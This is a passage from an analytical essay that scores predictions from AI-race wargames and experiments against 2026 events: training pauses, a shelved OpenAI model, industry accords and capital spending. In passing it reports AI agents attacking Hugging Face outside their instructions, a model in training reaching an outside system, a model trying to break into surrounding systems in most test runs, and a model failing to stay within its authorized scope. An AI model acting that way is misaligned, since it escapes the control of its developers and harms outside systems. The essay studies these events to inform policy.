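| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, from September 20 | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training resumed on October 1 without internet access |
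| OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | OpenAI still cited it in mid-November as a model it was holding back |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Its models' attacks on outside systems, probably | The pause lasted several weeks |

These events don't fit the broad claim that racing developers won't stop for safety. No rival had agreed to stop with OpenAI, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements also slow model releases.

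The pauses fit a lesser-known finding from Intelligence Rising, that players sometimes held back before anyone reached the last level. But they were short. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which is about 1.5% of a round in the game, where each round represents two years. A player could pause for that long without giving up anything the game records. The August pause also covered only some of OpenAI's training. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of holding back, because the company had planned to sell the model and was still withholding it weeks later.

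Teams in Intelligence Rising also tended to leave safety until late and then rush to fill the gaps, and OpenAI's account of its monitoring matches this fairly well. Before the Hugging Face attack, the company did not monitor all the runs in which its models used tools. When it later had AI agents attack its training systems, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This is only one company, though, and most organizations find neglected problems when they look for them after an accident.

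The facilitators of Intelligence Rising assumed that a pause makes the final system safer. OpenAI's record since July gives mixed evidence. The company used its August pause to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the systems it monitors. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in a test built around the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran that test, and the September escape came only weeks after the pause that should have prevented it.

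### Copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han's clearest finding was that volunteers tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and by the same statistics they tended to choose Safe after a rival chose Safe. The closest real case began on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. As a first step, Anthropic would bring in "embedded evaluators", whom International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes as outside inspectors with desks, badges and company laptops.

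Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered the same day that independent evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. His response is encouraging because it matched a competitor's precaution rather than a shortcut.

Developers had responded to one another before. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause pledge went the other way, since it gave its rivals' expected behavior as a reason. If developers respond to one another as the volunteers did, the outcome depends a lot on who moves first and in which direction.

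There are good reasons, however, to doubt that much copying took place in September. OpenAI had already paused its training in the summer, and Altman wrote that his company had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. The two companies were reacting to the same incidents, which would produce similar behavior even if neither copied the other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's essay the "right path forward", but in July he had already proposed an industry body to test models before release. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, wrote "Dario is right" and shared a July interview in which he had suggested that rivals examine one another's models. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes both responses. Musk isn't simply a rival, since Anthropic rents data-center capacity from him.

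Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). So of the four rivals, only OpenAI clearly copied a specific step. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The step OpenAI copied also demands less than a slowdown would. Players in the experiment gave up points and progress with every Safe choice, whereas inspectors need not slow a company down.

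The claim in the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is harder to check against events. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If he's right, OpenAI was behind, and it responded by pausing its training and postponing its stock market listing, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But OpenAI released Astra the same month, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, treats the two companies as joint leaders. If observers can't agree on who is behind, these events don't test the claim.

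### Agreeing to slow down

Teams in Intelligence Rising rarely agreed to slow down, usually tried too late, and often broke the agreements they made. In 2026 three efforts to coordinate produced a public text or announcement, and none of them limits the pace of development.

The earliest of these events was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the reasoning behind the prisoner's dilemma in the RAND model. They asked for the means to make an agreement but did not propose its terms.

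In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. The same month, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

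President Trump refused to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The same article quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. These remarks resemble the advice in RAND's *Two Moonshots*, where players who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This objection resembles the Soviet one to the Baruch Plan.

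The New Indian Express also applies a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to the dispute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. Cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't end this situation, but raising the laggard's estimate of the damage from a catastrophe does. If the model is right, sharing incident information with Beijing would do more for an agreement than export controls, which Amodei gives far more space.

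Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted to work with China immediately if a rogue AI was to blame for an attack. The July attack on Hugging Face also came from AI agents acting outside their instructions, and a US–China incident channel followed within about ten weeks. This is at most a weak match, because the attack was much smaller than the one in the game and the two governments had other reasons to talk.

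The prediction that rivals fail to agree on a slowdown has therefore held so far. The prediction that they break such agreements is untested because there have been none. Antitrust law complicates the comparison. Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could agree on limits to their progress, since competitors who coordinate their output normally risk prosecution. The volunteers who agreed to hold back in contest experiments faced no such law. If legal risk is all that stops the companies from making a deal, the outcome matches the games' prediction but has a different cause.

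Verification is another obstacle. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which nobody could detect reliably from a distance. A data center training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This supports the finding from Intelligence Rising that treaties worked better with serious verification, though the game's facilitators could have drawn on the same nuclear precedent.

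Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have both put more weight on binding rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but a company that is already ahead may also want one to protect its lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* contends that the rules would protect Anthropic by burdening newcomers who can't afford to comply.

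### Spending on the race

Participants in lottery contests spend more than the Nash equilibrium, by a median of 72%. Spending on AI is large. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% higher than the previous year's. Reports based on unnamed sources put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at over $65 billion in July (Reuters) and OpenAI's near $70 billion in September (Axios). The two combined are less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending.

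That ratio can't show overbidding. The four companies own the data centers, but the revenue belongs to two developers who rent part of them. The four also earn money from the data centers in other ways and will still have the buildings if they lose the race, so their spending isn't simply a bid. Most investment also comes before the revenue that should pay for it.

Even if the four companies' entire $725 billion were a bid, whether it was excessive would depend on the value of the prize. In a lottery contest, four equal players should together spend 75% of that value. The $725 billion total is therefore the equilibrium if each company values winning at about $967 billion, and 72% above the equilibrium if each values it at about $562 billion. Karpf notes that Anthropic boasts of a $30 trillion market for its products. That figure is possible sales, not profit, but if the prize were worth even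 a tenth of it, the equilibrium total would be $2.25 trillion and the four companies would be spending less than a third of that. The same budgets could be above or below the equilibrium depending on the prize, so this prediction has not been tested.

Heavy spending also has not displaced safety work in any way that outsiders can measure. OpenAI increased its spending on monitoring during the race, although it did so after an accident.

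### The scores, and how much to trust them

| Prediction | Event | Score | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays the final deployment over safety | Nobody has clearly reached that step | No test | Some people at OpenAI think Astra may be AGI |
| Racing developers won't stop for safety | OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Mismatch | The pauses were short and followed incidents |
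| A developer won't bind itself alone | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Match | Unclear tests and politics also played a part |
| Developers copy a rival's last move | OpenAI matched Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Match | Both were reacting to the same incidents |
| A developer that falls behind takes more risk | OpenAI paused while one critic thought Anthropic was winning | No test | Observers disagree about who is behind |
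| Rivals fail to agree on a slowdown | A voluntary accord and a dialogue, but no limits on pace | Match | Antitrust law may block a deal |
| Rivals break agreements to slow down | No such agreement exists | No test | None is in force to break |
| Rivals overspend | About $725 billion of planned investment in 2026 | No test | Nobody knows how much the companies value the prize |

Three matches and one mismatch are too few to estimate a success rate for the games, and the rows aren't independent. OpenAI's pauses and its pledge on evaluators both resulted from events during a few weeks in July, so a different accident, or none, would have changed half the table.

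The models of 2026 may also fall short of the radically transformative AI that Intelligence Rising is about. At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether the model qualifies (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If he's right, the strict prediction about final deployments gets harder to score. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over safety, which no team in the game did at the last step, but it then began releasing the model two days after rating its hacking ability Critical. A critic could call that either a delay or a rushed deployment.

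The motives for the pauses are uncertain too. A company whose software has broken into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lost customers, so stopping was prudent even for a firm that cared only about money. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic has confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and a reputation for caution may help sell its shares. The motives matter for forecasts because a developer that stops after an embarrassing break-in may not stop for a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

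### Were the games too pessimistic?

The games may have been too pessimistic, since in 2026 developers stopped training with rivals close behind them and no treaty in place, even though they considered it a large sacrifice. The games also lack several things that pushed the developers to stop. A team of two or three players has no staff who might sign a public letter or resign, as the Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon did in September after warning that the companies might not be able to control what they were building. The teams also have no outside inspectors. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and reported in October that they had not verified the repairs. Companies also don't face a last round, as the teams do.

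The other interpretation is that the situation the games describe has not yet occurred. According to Sharma, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, while OpenAI's two general training pauses lasted about 25 days in all. Each time, OpenAI itself decided when its defenses were good enough to restart. On this view, the developers have shown that they will stop to fix a fault, but it is not yet known whether they would give up first place.

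The two readings differ on how strongly a short pause now predicts a long one at the end. Suppose someone was 69% confident, after hearing of Intelligence Rising, that developers won't delay the final step. Suppose also that pauses like those of 2026 had a 70% chance of happening if developers would delay that step. If the pauses had a 60% chance of happening even if developers wouldn't delay it, the person's confidence should fall only to about 66%. If that chance was 20%, confidence should fall to about 39%. The results of Intelligence Rising favor the smaller change, because some groups paused early but no team waited at the end.
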